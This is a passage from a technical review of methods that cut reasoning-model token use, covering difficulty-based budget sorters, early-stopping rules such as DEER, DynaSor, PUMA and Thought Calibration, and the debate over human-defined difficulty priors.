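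Brown and colleagues also tried to predict each problem's whole curve. Predictions from the wording alone had a correlation of 0.444 with the true values, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions that used the model's internal activity reached 0.742, and the middle layers gave the best signal. Correlations and classification scores aren't directly comparable, so it is more useful to test which predictions lead to better budgets.

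With three classes, the best budgets solve a small optimisation problem:

$$\max_{b_1,b_2,b_3}\; \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k\,\mathrm{acc}_k(b_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k b_k \le B$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of questions in class $k$, $b_k$ the budget for each of them, $\mathrm{acc}_k$ the average accuracy of that class in the training data, and $B$ the average budget per question. If 20% of questions are easy, 60% medium and 20% hard, then budgets of 112, 160 and 48 tokens average 128. The software tries every combination of budgets and keeps the best one.

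Setting budgets by the three difficulty classes gave higher accuracy than setting them by predicted curves at every token total Brown and colleagues tested, even though the curves came from the better predictor, the one based on internal activity. The class-based budgets beat a uniform budget by up to 7.9 points with the same number of tokens. The curve-based budgets beat the uniform one only when the average was below roughly 100 tokens, and did worse above that. A coarse label is probably safer because each class uses an average over thousands of training problems, whereas an error in one problem's curve directly affects its budget.

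The results also complicate the complaint that fixed limits give hard questions too few tokens. When tokens were scarce, the best allocation gave most of them to easy questions, where each extra token produced the most correct answers, and gave hard questions the lowest priority.

*Thinking Economically* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from a different model. Qwen-Max, a strong Alibaba model, writes several solutions of different lengths to each training question, and the label is the number of steps in the shortest correct one. A router (a classifier that sends each question to a mode or setting) learns to predict "short", "medium" or "long", and the answering model is then told, for example, to use three to four steps. The cut-offs depend on the question set, so three steps count as medium in competition mathematics but long in primary-school mathematics.

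### Reading the model's internal state

DiffAdapt sorts questions by difficulty with a probe, a very small network whose input is the answering model's internal activity just after the model has read the question. The probe adds almost no delay because the model has to read the question anyway.

To make training data, Liu and colleagues took 300 mathematics questions from each of ten difficulty levels, which GPT-4o had assigned. The answering model tried each question ten times. They recorded how often it was right and its average entropy, a measure of how uncertain it was about each next token. For Qwen3-4B, the labels followed these rules:

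- At least 88% right, with entropy of at most 0.32, meant "Normal", with the full token limit.
- Less than 65% right meant "Hard", with half the limit.
- Anything else meant "Easy", with 40% of the limit and almost no reasoning.

These names can mislead, because a question that the model answers correctly and confidently ten times out of ten is "Normal", while one that it gets right seven times out of ten is "Easy". Liu and colleagues based the scheme on their finding that three models were more uncertain on the easiest questions than on those of medium difficulty, even though they answered the easiest ones well. They read this as overthinking. They cut the limit for hard questions because they expect the model to fail those anyway, while the HRBench judge gives a complex question unlimited reasoning. Which policy is better depends on whether more tokens would turn wrong answers into right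 ones, and a difficulty label alone doesn't show that.

DiffAdapt used 22.4% fewer tokens than the Normal strategy on Qwen3-4B and about 10% fewer on two other models, with similar or better accuracy. The probe was trained only on mathematics, but it also helped on MMLU-Pro, where one distilled DeepSeek-R1 model scored 36.5% against 30.7% for the baseline. Liu and colleagues tuned the three strategies on MATH500, one of their eight test sets, which weakens the evidence. The choice of thresholds seems to matter less, since Qwen3-4B did about as well with thresholds from another model family.

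### Comparing the model with and without reasoning

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *SynapseRoute*, decided against having people label questions. They argue that people's judgements of which questions need thinking are subjective, and that models can now solve without reasoning some questions that once seemed to require it. Instead, they had Qwen3-30B answer 6,365 multiple-choice medical questions both with and without thinking, and derived the labels from the results. If only one mode gave the right answer, they used that mode as the label. If both did, they used the cheaper one. If neither did, they left the question out of the training data.

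Since an answer without reasoning was always five tokens long, the rule amounts to checking whether the model got the question right without reasoning. The model did so for 57.8% of the questions, needed reasoning for another 34.7%, and got 7.5% wrong in both modes. The 57.8% overstates how many questions the model can handle without reasoning, because each mode had only one try and guessing among four options would succeed a quarter of the time.

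The router is simple. Standard software converts the question's text into numbers that represent its meaning, and logistic regression predicts the label from them. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 62% for always choosing "no reasoning". The whole system scored 83.9%, against 82.7% with reasoning always on and 57.7% with it always off. The 1.2-point gain over constant reasoning is 15 questions out of 1,273, which could be luck, but the system used 40% fewer tokens and 37% less time.

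### A budget for each part of a question

Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Plan and Budget*, sort within a question as well as between questions. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, splits the question into an ordered list of parts and scores the complexity of each. The answering model then works through the parts, with a stated token budget for each one:

$$b_j = \left\lfloor \frac{w_j\,\rho_j}{\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k}\cdot B \right\rfloor$$

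$B$ is the total budget, $w_j$ is part $j$'s share of the total complexity score, and $\rho_j$ is its schedule weight, which is usually higher for early parts. Suppose a question has three parts with complexity scores of 2, 1 and 1 and schedule weights of 3, 2 and 1. The products are 6, 2 and 1, so a budget of 900 tokens divides into 600, 200 and 100.

In the theory behind the schedule, the uncertainty left in a part after $b$ tokens is $c/b^{\beta}$, and the ideal budget depends on each part's $c$ and $\beta$. Estimating those would take too much sampling to be worthwhile, so Lin and colleagues instead base the schedule on the assumption that uncertainty is highest early on, when the model is interpreting the problem and choosing an approach.

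Their results on MATH500 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters separate the effects of the different components:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.4% | 2,287 |
| Question and one overall budget | 90.8% | 1,811 |
| Plan and one overall budget | 92.6% | 1,661 |
| Plan and equal budgets for each part | 92.3% | 1,575 |
| Plan and budgets by complexity score | 92.6% | 1,558 |
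| Plan and budgets by score, favouring early parts | 93.0% | 1,469 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from the plan. The complexity scores saved only 17 tokens compared with equal budgets, and they slightly increased token use on the other three models tested. Favouring early parts helped more than the scores did. Planning takes only about 15 seconds of a process that lasts 220 seconds or more, but these results are weak evidence that a model's difficulty ratings are worth having.

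### What people choose and what the model's results decide

Human judgement plays the largest part in *Think How to Think* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the psychological theory that people size up a task before choosing between quick intuition and slow deliberation. The researchers fine-tune reasoning models to begin each trace by remarking either that the question is simple and they should think quickly, or that it is difficult and they should think thoroughly. In their tests, they counted all primary-school problems as easy and all AIME problems as hard, and classed other competition problems by their published difficulty levels.

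The training worked well by that standard. It raised the share of primary-school problems that a 7-billion-parameter model labelled easy from 14.9% to 98.3%. The model's traces on those problems fell from 1,057 tokens to 275, and its accuracy rose slightly. On AIME, it used 29% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 50%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that models of different sizes should find different questions hard. They still applied one difficulty standard to all their models, which ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They suggest using each model's own success rate instead, but say this would take a lot of computation. Their standard also assumes that questions people find hard are hard for the model. DAST, AdaptThink and AdaCtrl likewise train the answering model to adjust its own reasoning.

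The table shows how much each sorter depends on people's choices:

| Sorter | What people chose | What model results supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt, Ning and colleagues | Three levels, the words that describe them, the available budgets | Nothing |
| TALE | Guide figures for three levels | Nothing |
| Wording classifier, Brown and colleagues | Three levels, cut-offs at the top and bottom fifths | The answering model's success rate, and the tokens for each level |
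| Step router, Gao and colleagues | Three levels, cut-offs for each question set | Another model's shortest correct solution |
| DiffAdapt probe, Liu and colleagues | Three strategies, thresholds for the labels | The answering model's success rate and uncertainty, and search results for the token limits |
| Medical router, Zhang and colleagues | Two modes, the rule that the cheaper one wins | Whether the answering model succeeded in each mode |
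| Plan and Budget, Lin and colleagues | The schedule over parts, the total budget | A small model's complexity scores |
| Think How to Think, Liu and colleagues | Two levels, which question sets count as easy | Which worked solutions were correct |

### How sorting compares with other ways of switching

Ning and colleagues compared the judge prompt with two other ways of switching reasoning on and off, across six models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science and programming. The first uses a single prompt that tells the model to reason briefly on simple problems and thoroughly on complex ones, and the model decides as it answers. The second has the model answer without reasoning. If the model was uncertain about too many of its tokens, the software discards that answer and starts again with reasoning.

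The reported averages for Qwen3.5-9B are all ten points lower than the mean of the five scores behind them, apparently because of an arithmetic error. This doesn't affect the differences between methods, so the table shows each method's change relative to always reasoning, first in accuracy (percentage points) and then in tokens.

| Model | Never reason | Judge first | Model decides as it answers | Restart if uncertain |
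|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +6.9, −47% | +2.2, −7% | +1.4, +10% | +2.3, +33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.5, −66% | +3.2, −13% | +6.7, −24% | +4.9, +29% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −11.9, −96% | −7.2, −54% | −3.5, −80% | +0.4, +4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −24.5, −93% | −12.3, −45% | −5.2, −39% | −7.6, −26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −3.7, −47% | +1.5, −16% | +7.3, +3% | +8.4, +31% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −1.6, −73% | +3.9, −17% | +6.9, −17% | +0.6, +16% |

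Judging a question's difficulty first saved tokens on every model, but it lowered accuracy by 7 points on gpt-oss and 12 on Seed-OSS, the two models that depended most on reasoning. On the other four, reasoning added less than four points or lowered accuracy, so wrongly calling a question simple did little harm. Letting the model decide as it answered was more accurate than judging first on five of the six models. Reasoning on every question may have done poorly on the two Qwen models partly because of the test settings. The models always took the most probable next token, which can trap a reasoning model in a loop, and were cut off at 32,768 tokens.

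Training improved the judge on Qwen3.5-9B. Ning and colleagues ran mathematics questions in every mode and labelled each question with the mode that gave correct answers using the fewest tokens. A router trained on those labels used 31% fewer tokens than the untrained judge, and one trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for short correct answers, used 65% fewer. Accuracy barely changed with either router, so the untrained judge had evidently been sending many questions to reasoning unnecessarily.

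Even a well-trained sorter has to classify a question's difficulty before the model has written anything. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of DiffAdapt, since its probe can't respond to complexity that emerges only during reasoning.

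## The case for stopping when the reasoning looks finished

Early stopping doesn't require anyone to judge in advance how hard a question is or how long the reasoning should be. A question that turns out harder than it looked gets more tokens.

The argument for stopping when the reasoning looks finished is that how much reasoning a question needs becomes clear only as the model works on it. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on AIME 2024 with a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of 14 billion parameters. They cut each finished trace at several points between 20% and 90% of its length and forced an answer at each cut. About 75% of the problems had at least one cut that gave the right answer, and for 36.7% such a cut came in the first half. The best place to cut also varied between question sets. When cut after a fifth of its reasoning, the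 model kept 60.8% of its right answers on MATH-500 but only 35.1% on GPQA.

The savings from stopping early depend on what counts as a settled answer. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) forced a distilled 32-billion-parameter model to answer after every sentence of its traces and found the point after which the answer never changed again. That point was usually near the start on factual questions from web searches, typically about 80% of the way through on primary-school and competition mathematics, and about 90% on GPQA and AIME 2024. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* put 41% to 52% of tokens after the answer, but it counted from the first time a trial answer matched the final one. The two results are compatible if models often reach an answer, leave it and come back. A rule that stops at the first appearance of an answer saves more tokens,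 but it stops some traces that would have reached a different answer.

### The general algorithm

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of the field, describe every early-stopping method as a combination of four parts:

1. A checkpoint function determines when to check, for example every 64 tokens or whenever the model writes "Wait".
2. A verifier measures something about the trace so far, such as the answer the model would give now or how confident it is in that answer.
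3. A stopping rule turns the measurement into a decision to stop or continue.
4. A stopping text, usually the end-of-thinking token, closes the trace and makes the model answer.

In symbols, with $x$ for the question and $r_t$ for the trace up to token $t$, the verifier $\pi$ and the stopping rule $G$ give

$$u_t = \pi(x, r_t), \qquad d_t = G(u_t, r_t)$$

If $d_t = 0$, the model keeps reasoning. If $d_t = 1$, the software adds the stopping text $\tau$, and the model writes its answer from $x$, $r_t$ and $\tau$.

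An old puzzle shows the parts at work. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Suppose a model would write this trace (the trace and all the numbers are invented):

1. The two cost 1.10 together, and the bat costs 1 more.
2. Call the ball b. The bat is b + 1, so 2b + 1 = 1.10.
3. Then 2b = 0.10, so b = 0.05.
4. Wait, let me check. 1.05 + 0.05 = 1.10, and the difference is 1.
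5. Alternatively, try 10 cents. The bat would be 1.10 and the total 1.20, which is too much.

After every line of the model's reasoning, the software asks for a trial answer and notes the probability the model gives it. It stops the reasoning when the answer matches the previous one and its probability is at least 0.95.

| Check after line | Trial answer | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
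| 1 | 10 cents | 0.91 | Continue |
| 2 | 5 cents | 0.88 | Continue |
| 3 | 5 cents | 0.97 | Stop |

The model answers 5 cents and never writes lines 4 and 5. A rule that stopped at any probability above 0.90 would have ended the trace after line 1, with the wrong answer. Most of the work on early stopping goes into the verifier and the rule, because the signal to stop has to come late enough for the answer to be right but early enough to save computation.

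### Trial answers that stop changing

The simplest signal to stop is that the model keeps giving the same answer. Liu and Wang's version, Answer Convergence, makes the model give a trial answer after each sentence of its reasoning and stops once the same answer has come up a set number of times in a row. It needs no training and no correct answers to check against.

They also trained a more elaborate version called Learn-to-Stop. After each sentence, a small network reads the activity in the model's last layer and estimates the probability that the answer has settled. Its training labels come from the model's own traces: every sentence from the point where the trial answer stopped changing counts as a place to stop. These are the results for QwQ-32B, with average tokens in brackets:

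| Question set | Full trace | Answer Convergence | Learn-to-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 41.6% (646) | 43.0% (355) | 43.0% (336) |
| Primary-school mathematics | 96.8% (755) | 89.0% (343) | 96.6% (419) |
| MATH-500 | 98.0% (2,997) | 59.0% (684) | 93.0% (2,050) |
| GPQA | 25.3% (6,558) | 15.2% (1,255) | 24.2% (3,988) |
| AIME 2024 | 76.7% (12,160) | 20.0% (2,335) | – |

Simple agreement works on factual questions but fails badly on hard mathematics, where accuracy fell by 39 points on MATH-500 and 57 on AIME. A trial answer can stay the same from one sentence to the next just because the model has done little new work in between. Learn-to-Stop did much better, though it still lost five points on MATH-500. The GPQA row is uninformative, since guessing among four options would score 25%.

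Liu and Wang illustrate Learn-to-Stop with a word problem about Carlos, who spends $90 planting a lemon tree that earns him $7.50 a year after costs. The question is how many years pass before he starts earning money. With its full trace, the model divided 90 by 7.5, double-checked and answered 12. With Learn-to-Stop, it skipped the double-check and gave the same answer. But after 12 years Carlos has only broken even, so the answer should be 13. Stopping early did not make the answer worse, because the double-check missed the mistake too. Agreement measures whether an answer has settled, so it does not detect mistakes like this one.

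DynaSor, from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, spaces its checks further apart. Every 64 tokens, the software adds the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and an opening for the final answer. It records what the model fills in, deletes the whole exchange, and lets the trace continue. An answer that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm" doesn't count. At check $k$, the software calculates the share of the last $w$ trial answers that match the newest one:

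$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbb{I}[y_j = y_k]$$

Here $y_j$ is the trial answer at check $j$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the last four answers are 96, 102, 102 and 102, the share is 0.75. The trace ends when the share reaches a threshold.

Fu and colleagues tested DynaSor on distilled DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, it used 11% to 29% fewer tokens at the same accuracy. The reductions were concentrated in a minority of questions. On the tenth of problems where they were largest, it used 34% fewer tokens on AIME and 53% fewer on MATH-500. They also prove that if trial answers agree for long enough, they match the answer the full trace would give. The proof assumes that the model's predictions eventually settle into a stable pattern, so it can't rule out a correction after a long run of identical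 answers. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) found that such corrections are common enough to make agreement alone an unsafe reason to stop.

### Confidence at turning points

DEER, the method Yang and colleagues built on their cutting experiment, checks for confidence instead of agreement. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it is about to write a word that marks a change of direction, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".
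2. The software puts a prompt for the final answer in place of that word, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The software averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, the software closes the trace and the model writes its full answer. Otherwise it deletes the trial answer, and the model carries on from the turning point.

For a trial answer of $n$ tokens, the confidence is

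$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_{a \in V}\, p(a)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $p(a)$ the probability of token $a$ at position $t$. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 1.00 scores 0.98. DEER uses "Wait" in the opposite way to budget forcing, which adds the word to prolong a trace.

On one infinite-sum problem in the paper, the full trace ran to more than 5,000 tokens, while DEER stopped at the first turning point, after 1,037 tokens, and gave the same answer. Across four distilled DeepSeek models and four sets of mathematics and science questions, traces were 31% to 43% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The gains in accuracy are less certain than the reductions in length, because the average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 MATH problems. Without three extra correct AIME answers, the 14-billion-parameter model would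 have lost accuracy overall. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) later reported results for 11 models and 10 benchmarks in the conference version of the paper, with traces 19.1% to 80.1% shorter and accuracy 0.3% to 5.0% higher.

A known weakness of confidence is that a model can give a wrong trial answer a high probability. This happens often enough with Alibaba's Qwen3 models that DEER also requires them to produce the end-of-thinking token themselves right after the trial answer. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is Thinking Enough?* that removing this requirement lowered accuracy on MATH-500.

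### Asking the model whether its working suffices

In Xiang and colleagues' own method, DTSR, the model rates the trace. They found the earliest point in each of Qwen3-32B's traces at which the model could already answer correctly. The next words were often a cue such as "Wait" or "But let me", so they made a list of six trigger phrases.

When the model writes one of the phrases, and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check, the software gives the model a separate prompt with the question and the trace so far. The model rates how sufficient the trace is from 0 to 100, and the software ends the trace only if the score is 100. In one mathematics example, the model gave a score of 75 at the first check and 100 at the fourth.

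Because DTSR never needs a trial answer, it can handle tasks where answers are long or hard to compare, such as programs and essays. This table gives the results on five sets of mathematics and science questions:

| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, DTSR | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 81.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 84.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 84.6% | 28.9% |

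On programming questions, DTSR cut length by more than half with a small loss of accuracy. All three models belong to one family. Xiang and colleagues compared thresholds and gaps on MATH-500, also one of the five test sets.

How the software asks for the rating matters. When Xiang and colleagues asked the model in the middle of its own trace instead of in a separate prompt, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.0% to 94.2%, a difference of only four questions, but length rose substantially, from 2,247 tokens to 3,254. They conclude that a model judges a trace better when it reads it as someone else's work.

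### Probes on the model's internal state

Trial answers and ratings both make the model write extra text, whereas a probe reads activity that the model produces anyway. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits each trace into steps at paragraph breaks followed by "wait" or "but", and trains linear probes on the last layer's average activity over each step. One probe predicts whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped now, another whether its answer would match the one it gives after the full trace, and a third whether the step attempts an answer without adding anything new.

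The method's distinctive feature is how it sets the threshold. It uses a statistical procedure called Learn then Test:

1. The researchers set aside calibration questions that the probe has not trained on, 450 in this case.
2. They start with the most cautious threshold and add up its losses. A loss is near 1 when the probe was sure but the answer would still have changed, and near 0 when the probe was sure and right.
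3. They calculate how likely so small a total would be if the true error rate were at the tolerated level.
4. If it is unlikely enough, the threshold passes and they try a less cautious one. At the first failure, they go back to the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the tolerated error is 10%, so that 45 losses in 450 would be typical of a threshold at the limit. (The counts are invented.) A threshold with 30 losses passes, because a total that low would come up only about 1% of the time. One with 40 losses fails, because that would happen about 24% of the time. The resulting guarantee has the form

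$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[R(y_t)\right] \le \delta\right) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $R(y_t)$ is the loss from stopping with the thoughts $y_t$, $\delta$ is the tolerated average loss, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that the calibration questions were unrepresentative enough to mislead.

This is stronger than a threshold picked by eye, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge two limits. It holds only if future questions resemble the calibration questions. It also works only for agreement with the full trace, not for correctness, since a model may never get some questions right however long it reasons. The probe for correctness was overconfident, and the probe for agreement carried over better to new question sets, even though it was trained without right answers.

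In a test of only 50 questions, similar to those its probe was trained on, Thought Calibration cut reasoning by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy across three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, which the probe wasn't trained on, it cut a distilled 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning by at most 20%, and on MATH-500 it did no better than a fixed token limit. The lower figure is more useful for anyone who can't predict which questions users will ask.

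In one trace, the model had to find the remainder when the 1,994th term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. The agreement probe gave a probability of 0.34 at step 37 and 0.72 at step 38, when the model first reached the right answer, 63. The probability fell to 0.48 at step 40, while the model rechecked its formula, and rose to 0.985 at step 41, when the model arrived at 63 again. The trace had 48 steps, so stopping early could have saved only the last few.

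*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a larger detector to recognise when the trace first reaches the model's final answer. Another model, Qwen3-30B, marks that position in finished traces. The detector copies the reasoning model's last layer and adds a small prediction unit. At every token it predicts whether the answer has already appeared, and the trace ends when a majority of the last ten predictions are positive.

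TERMINATOR shortened the reasoning traces of two Qwen3 and two Ministral models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by 14% to 55% on average on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA and a programming test. Its training data included earlier AIME contests and problems from the collection that MATH-500 comes from, which probably helped. When Nagle and colleagues trained it on one subject and tested it on another, it usually stopped later and removed fewer tokens. A version trained on programming removed only 4% of the tokens on GPQA.

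### Steps that repeat what came before

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* objects that trial answers can settle while the model is still exploring. Its method, PUMA, checks whether reasoning steps repeat the same meaning. A small language model, which the researchers trained to tell new progress from restatement, turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its content. If a step's list is close enough to the previous one, PUMA marks a possible stopping point.

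PUMA then takes a trial answer at the first marked point and another at the next. It stops the reasoning if the model gave the first answer a confidence above 0.98, the two answers match, and confidence hasn't dropped by more than 0.03. In the bat-and-ball trace, line 4 restates line 3, so PUMA would probably mark it and wait for another repetition. After 50 steps, a separate rule ends the trace when there is a run of repetitive steps and some earlier trial answer had a confidence above 0.8.

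Across five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics and science questions, PUMA used an average of 26.2% fewer tokens, counting those spent on trial answers, with no overall loss of accuracy. The saving varied by subject. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model saved 38.6% on MATH-500 and 4.0% on GPQA.

On that model, PUMA without its repetition detector checked answers at every step, saved 46.0% instead of 35.6%, and lost 4.1 points of accuracy. Without the confidence condition, it lost 6.5 points. Without the rule for circular traces, the saving fell to 22.6%. That rule mostly cut off reasoning on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so part of the saving comes from ending failed attempts sooner.

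The researchers also used PUMA's stopping points as training data to teach a model to stop without outside software. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 67.0% on three question sets and saved 34.9% of its tokens, while PUMA itself scored 66.2% and saved 24.3%.

### Thresholds that adjust during use

A fixed threshold has the same drawback as a fixed token limit, because one value has to suit every question. *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents REFRAIN, which detects reflection that adds nothing new and adjusts its threshold as it works. It sets the threshold with a multi-armed bandit, a standard method for choosing among options whose value is unknown.

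This kind of bandit treats each possible threshold as a slot machine. It averages each threshold's recent results, adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and picks the one with the highest total. Because it counts only recent results, its choice can shift if the questions become harder. REFRAIN doesn't need to know the right answers or train the model. On four benchmarks and two model families, it used 20% to 55% fewer tokens than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with equal or better accuracy.

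### The cost of checking

A check that makes the model write something is only worthwhile if it saves more tokens than it uses. In the bat-and-ball example, three trial answers of ten tokens each would use 30 tokens to avoid perhaps 60. But a trial answer that is a program can run to hundreds of tokens, and some models may write "Wait" dozens of times.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges*, which proposes PUMA, counted every token that DEER, DynaSor and PUMA generated, including discarded ones. On GPQA, an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model used about four times as many tokens with DEER as without it. On programming questions, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model used about three times as many with DynaSor. The paper was testing competitors to its own method and may not have used the best settings for them, but trial answers use tokens even when they are discarded. PUMA takes trial answers only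 at repetitive steps, and its detector added 0.4% to 1.1% to the running time. PUMA made two distilled models 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast, while DEER made both slower.

Xiang and colleagues' timings also support this. On MATH-500, full reasoning took 3.1 seconds per question, DTSR 1.9 and DEER 4.2, although DEER used far fewer tokens than full reasoning. Part of the gap arose because their implementation of DEER made all the questions in a batch wait for one another before each check, whereas DTSR let them proceed separately. Yang and colleagues describe a way to evaluate a trial answer while the model continues reasoning, so the user doesn't wait for the evaluation, though it still requires computation.

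Probes use less computation because they generate no text. TERMINATOR slowed Qwen3-8B's output by 10.8%, from 151.5 to 135.2 tokens a second, but the shorter traces cut the average wait on MATH-500 problems from 32.7 seconds to 14.1. Probes take more work to prepare, since TERMINATOR requires collecting and labelling tens of thousands of traces and training a separate detector for each model.

When this extra compute is counted, early stopping doesn't always beat a fixed token budget. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) built a procedure that tests learned stopping rules and fixed budgets on an operator's own questions, counts the compute used for trial answers, and picks the option that uses the least compute while meeting an accuracy requirement. Neither type was consistently better across four models and five benchmarks.

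All these methods need access to the trace as the model writes it, and most also need token probabilities or the model's internal activity. Customers of a closed commercial model therefore depend on whatever stopping rule the provider has built in.

### What people choose

Early stopping removes the need to set a length, but it leaves other settings for people to choose:

| Method | What people fixed | Where the threshold came from |
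|---|---|---|
| Answer Convergence | A check after every sentence | A set number of matching answers |
| DynaSor | The 64-token gap, the wording of the prompt, the hesitation words | Measurements on earlier runs |
| DEER | The words that count as turning points | Experiment |
| DTSR | Six trigger phrases, the 64-token gap, the 0–100 scale | Comparison on MATH-500 |
| Thought Calibration | How to split steps, the tolerated error | Learn then Test on 450 questions |
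| TERMINATOR | The event to detect, the training questions | A majority of ten predictions |
| PUMA | What counts as repetition, the limits for confidence and long traces | Held-out data for similarity, cautious manual values for the rest |
| REFRAIN | What counts as redundant reflection | Adjustment during use |

These choices affect how long a model reasons, though less directly than a token limit does. Researchers also set them differently for the same method. Xiang and colleagues describe DynaSor as stopping after three matching answers, while Nagle and colleagues required eight when they tested it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* raised PUMA's similarity threshold from 0.35 to 0.50 for programming questions.

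Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, argue that thresholds rarely carry over from one model or question set to another. Their method needs no calibration questions. It accumulates evidence along the trace and stops when that evidence is strong enough, with a limit on the rate of false alarms that the user still has to set. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a stopping policy to continue only when the expected improvement in the answer justifies the extra tokens, so somebody has to decide how much improvement is enough.

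## The objection that these methods build in human judgement

Fixed limits, difficulty sorters and early stopping all depend on human choices, such as the number of tokens, the difficulty levels or the list of words that trigger a check. Some researchers object that these choices reflect what people find hard, and that a model should reason for as long as its own abilities require.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *Aware First, Think Less*. (They are a different team from the Chen and Xu who asked models for 2 plus 3.) They write that current methods often rely on "human-defined difficulty priors", meaning assumptions about difficulty that people settle in advance. They argue that a weak model may still need long exploration to answer a question labelled "simple", and may later learn to answer a "complex" one quickly. Their objection would apply even to a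 perfectly accurate estimate of how hard people find a question.

In *Let LLMs Break Free from Overthinking via Self-Braking Tuning*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that existing approaches "often rely on external interventions", including token budgets and elaborate training schemes. They want a model to recognise for itself when more reasoning is redundant, much as people stop once they feel sure enough. This ideal comes from human reasoning, and they could hold it even if people and models found the same questions hard.

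The usual description of the field is open to Chen and colleagues' objection. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes adaptive methods as ones that adjust reasoning to "input difficulty". This phrase treats difficulty as a property of the question, without specifying who finds it difficult.

### The argument and its targets

The argument has four steps:

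1. People choose the limits, difficulty levels or labels that determine how long a model reasons.
2. What people find hard need not be what a given model finds hard.
3. A model's abilities change while developers train it, so a label that fits at the start may not fit later.
4. Fixed human choices therefore give some questions too much reasoning and others too little.

The conclusion also depends on the mismatch being common and large. If people's ratings and a model's results usually agree, the waste may be too small to justify measuring every model separately.

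The objection has little force against a fixed token limit. A person picks the limit, but without judging how hard any question is. The limit wastes tokens on easy questions because it is the same for every question, not because it reflects human ideas of difficulty. An operator who sets the limit from an accuracy curve is also relying on the model's own results, and can measure a new curve whenever the model changes.

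Difficulty sorters are more open to this objection, though some much more than others. *Think How to Think* applied one human standard of difficulty to all its models, which is the practice Chen and colleagues criticise. DiffAdapt, Brown and colleagues' classifier and the medical router SynapseRoute instead take their labels from the answering model's successes and failures. Those labels describe only one version of one model, so a company that replaces its model has to collect them again. Otherwise, the sorter may keep sending questions to long reasoning when the new model could answer them without it.

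Early stopping uses no difficulty labels, so a mismatch between human and model difficulty hardly affects it. People do choose its settings, and a bad threshold can end a trace too soon, but that error doesn't depend on whether a person would have found the question hard. Zhao and colleagues' complaint fits early stopping better, though a user who gets the same answer after the same number of tokens has little reason to care whether outside software or the model's own training ended the trace. In practice, the difference is that a model that stops by itself needs no trial answers and no software with access to the trace.

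The point about changing ability applies mostly during training, since a model's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it. It therefore matters most for methods that train a model to adjust the length of its own reasoning, which Chen and colleagues set out to replace.

### How DR. SAF measures difficulty

Chen and colleagues call their replacement DR. SAF, for Dynamic Reasoning-Boundary Self-Awareness Framework. It fine-tunes a reasoning model by reinforcement learning so that the model writes less on questions it has mastered. It builds on GRPO, a standard training method that compares several answers to the same question:

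1. The model answers a training question 12 times. Each time, it first judges whether it has mastered the question.
2. The software counts the right answers, which gives the success rate $p$.
3. Each answer gets a score for correctness, length and the accuracy of the model's judgement.
4. Training makes answers that score above a reference level more likely and those below it less likely.

The score of answer $y$ is the sum of three rewards:

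$$R(y) = R_{\text{acc}}(y) + R_{\text{len}}(y) + R_{\text{aware}}(y)$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The length reward is

$$R_{\text{len}}(y) = \begin{cases} \delta_{\text{comp}} & \text{if } p > 90\% \text{ and } \ell \le \tilde{\ell} \\ \delta_{\text{ext}} & \text{if } p < 10\% \text{ and } \ell > \tilde{\ell} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

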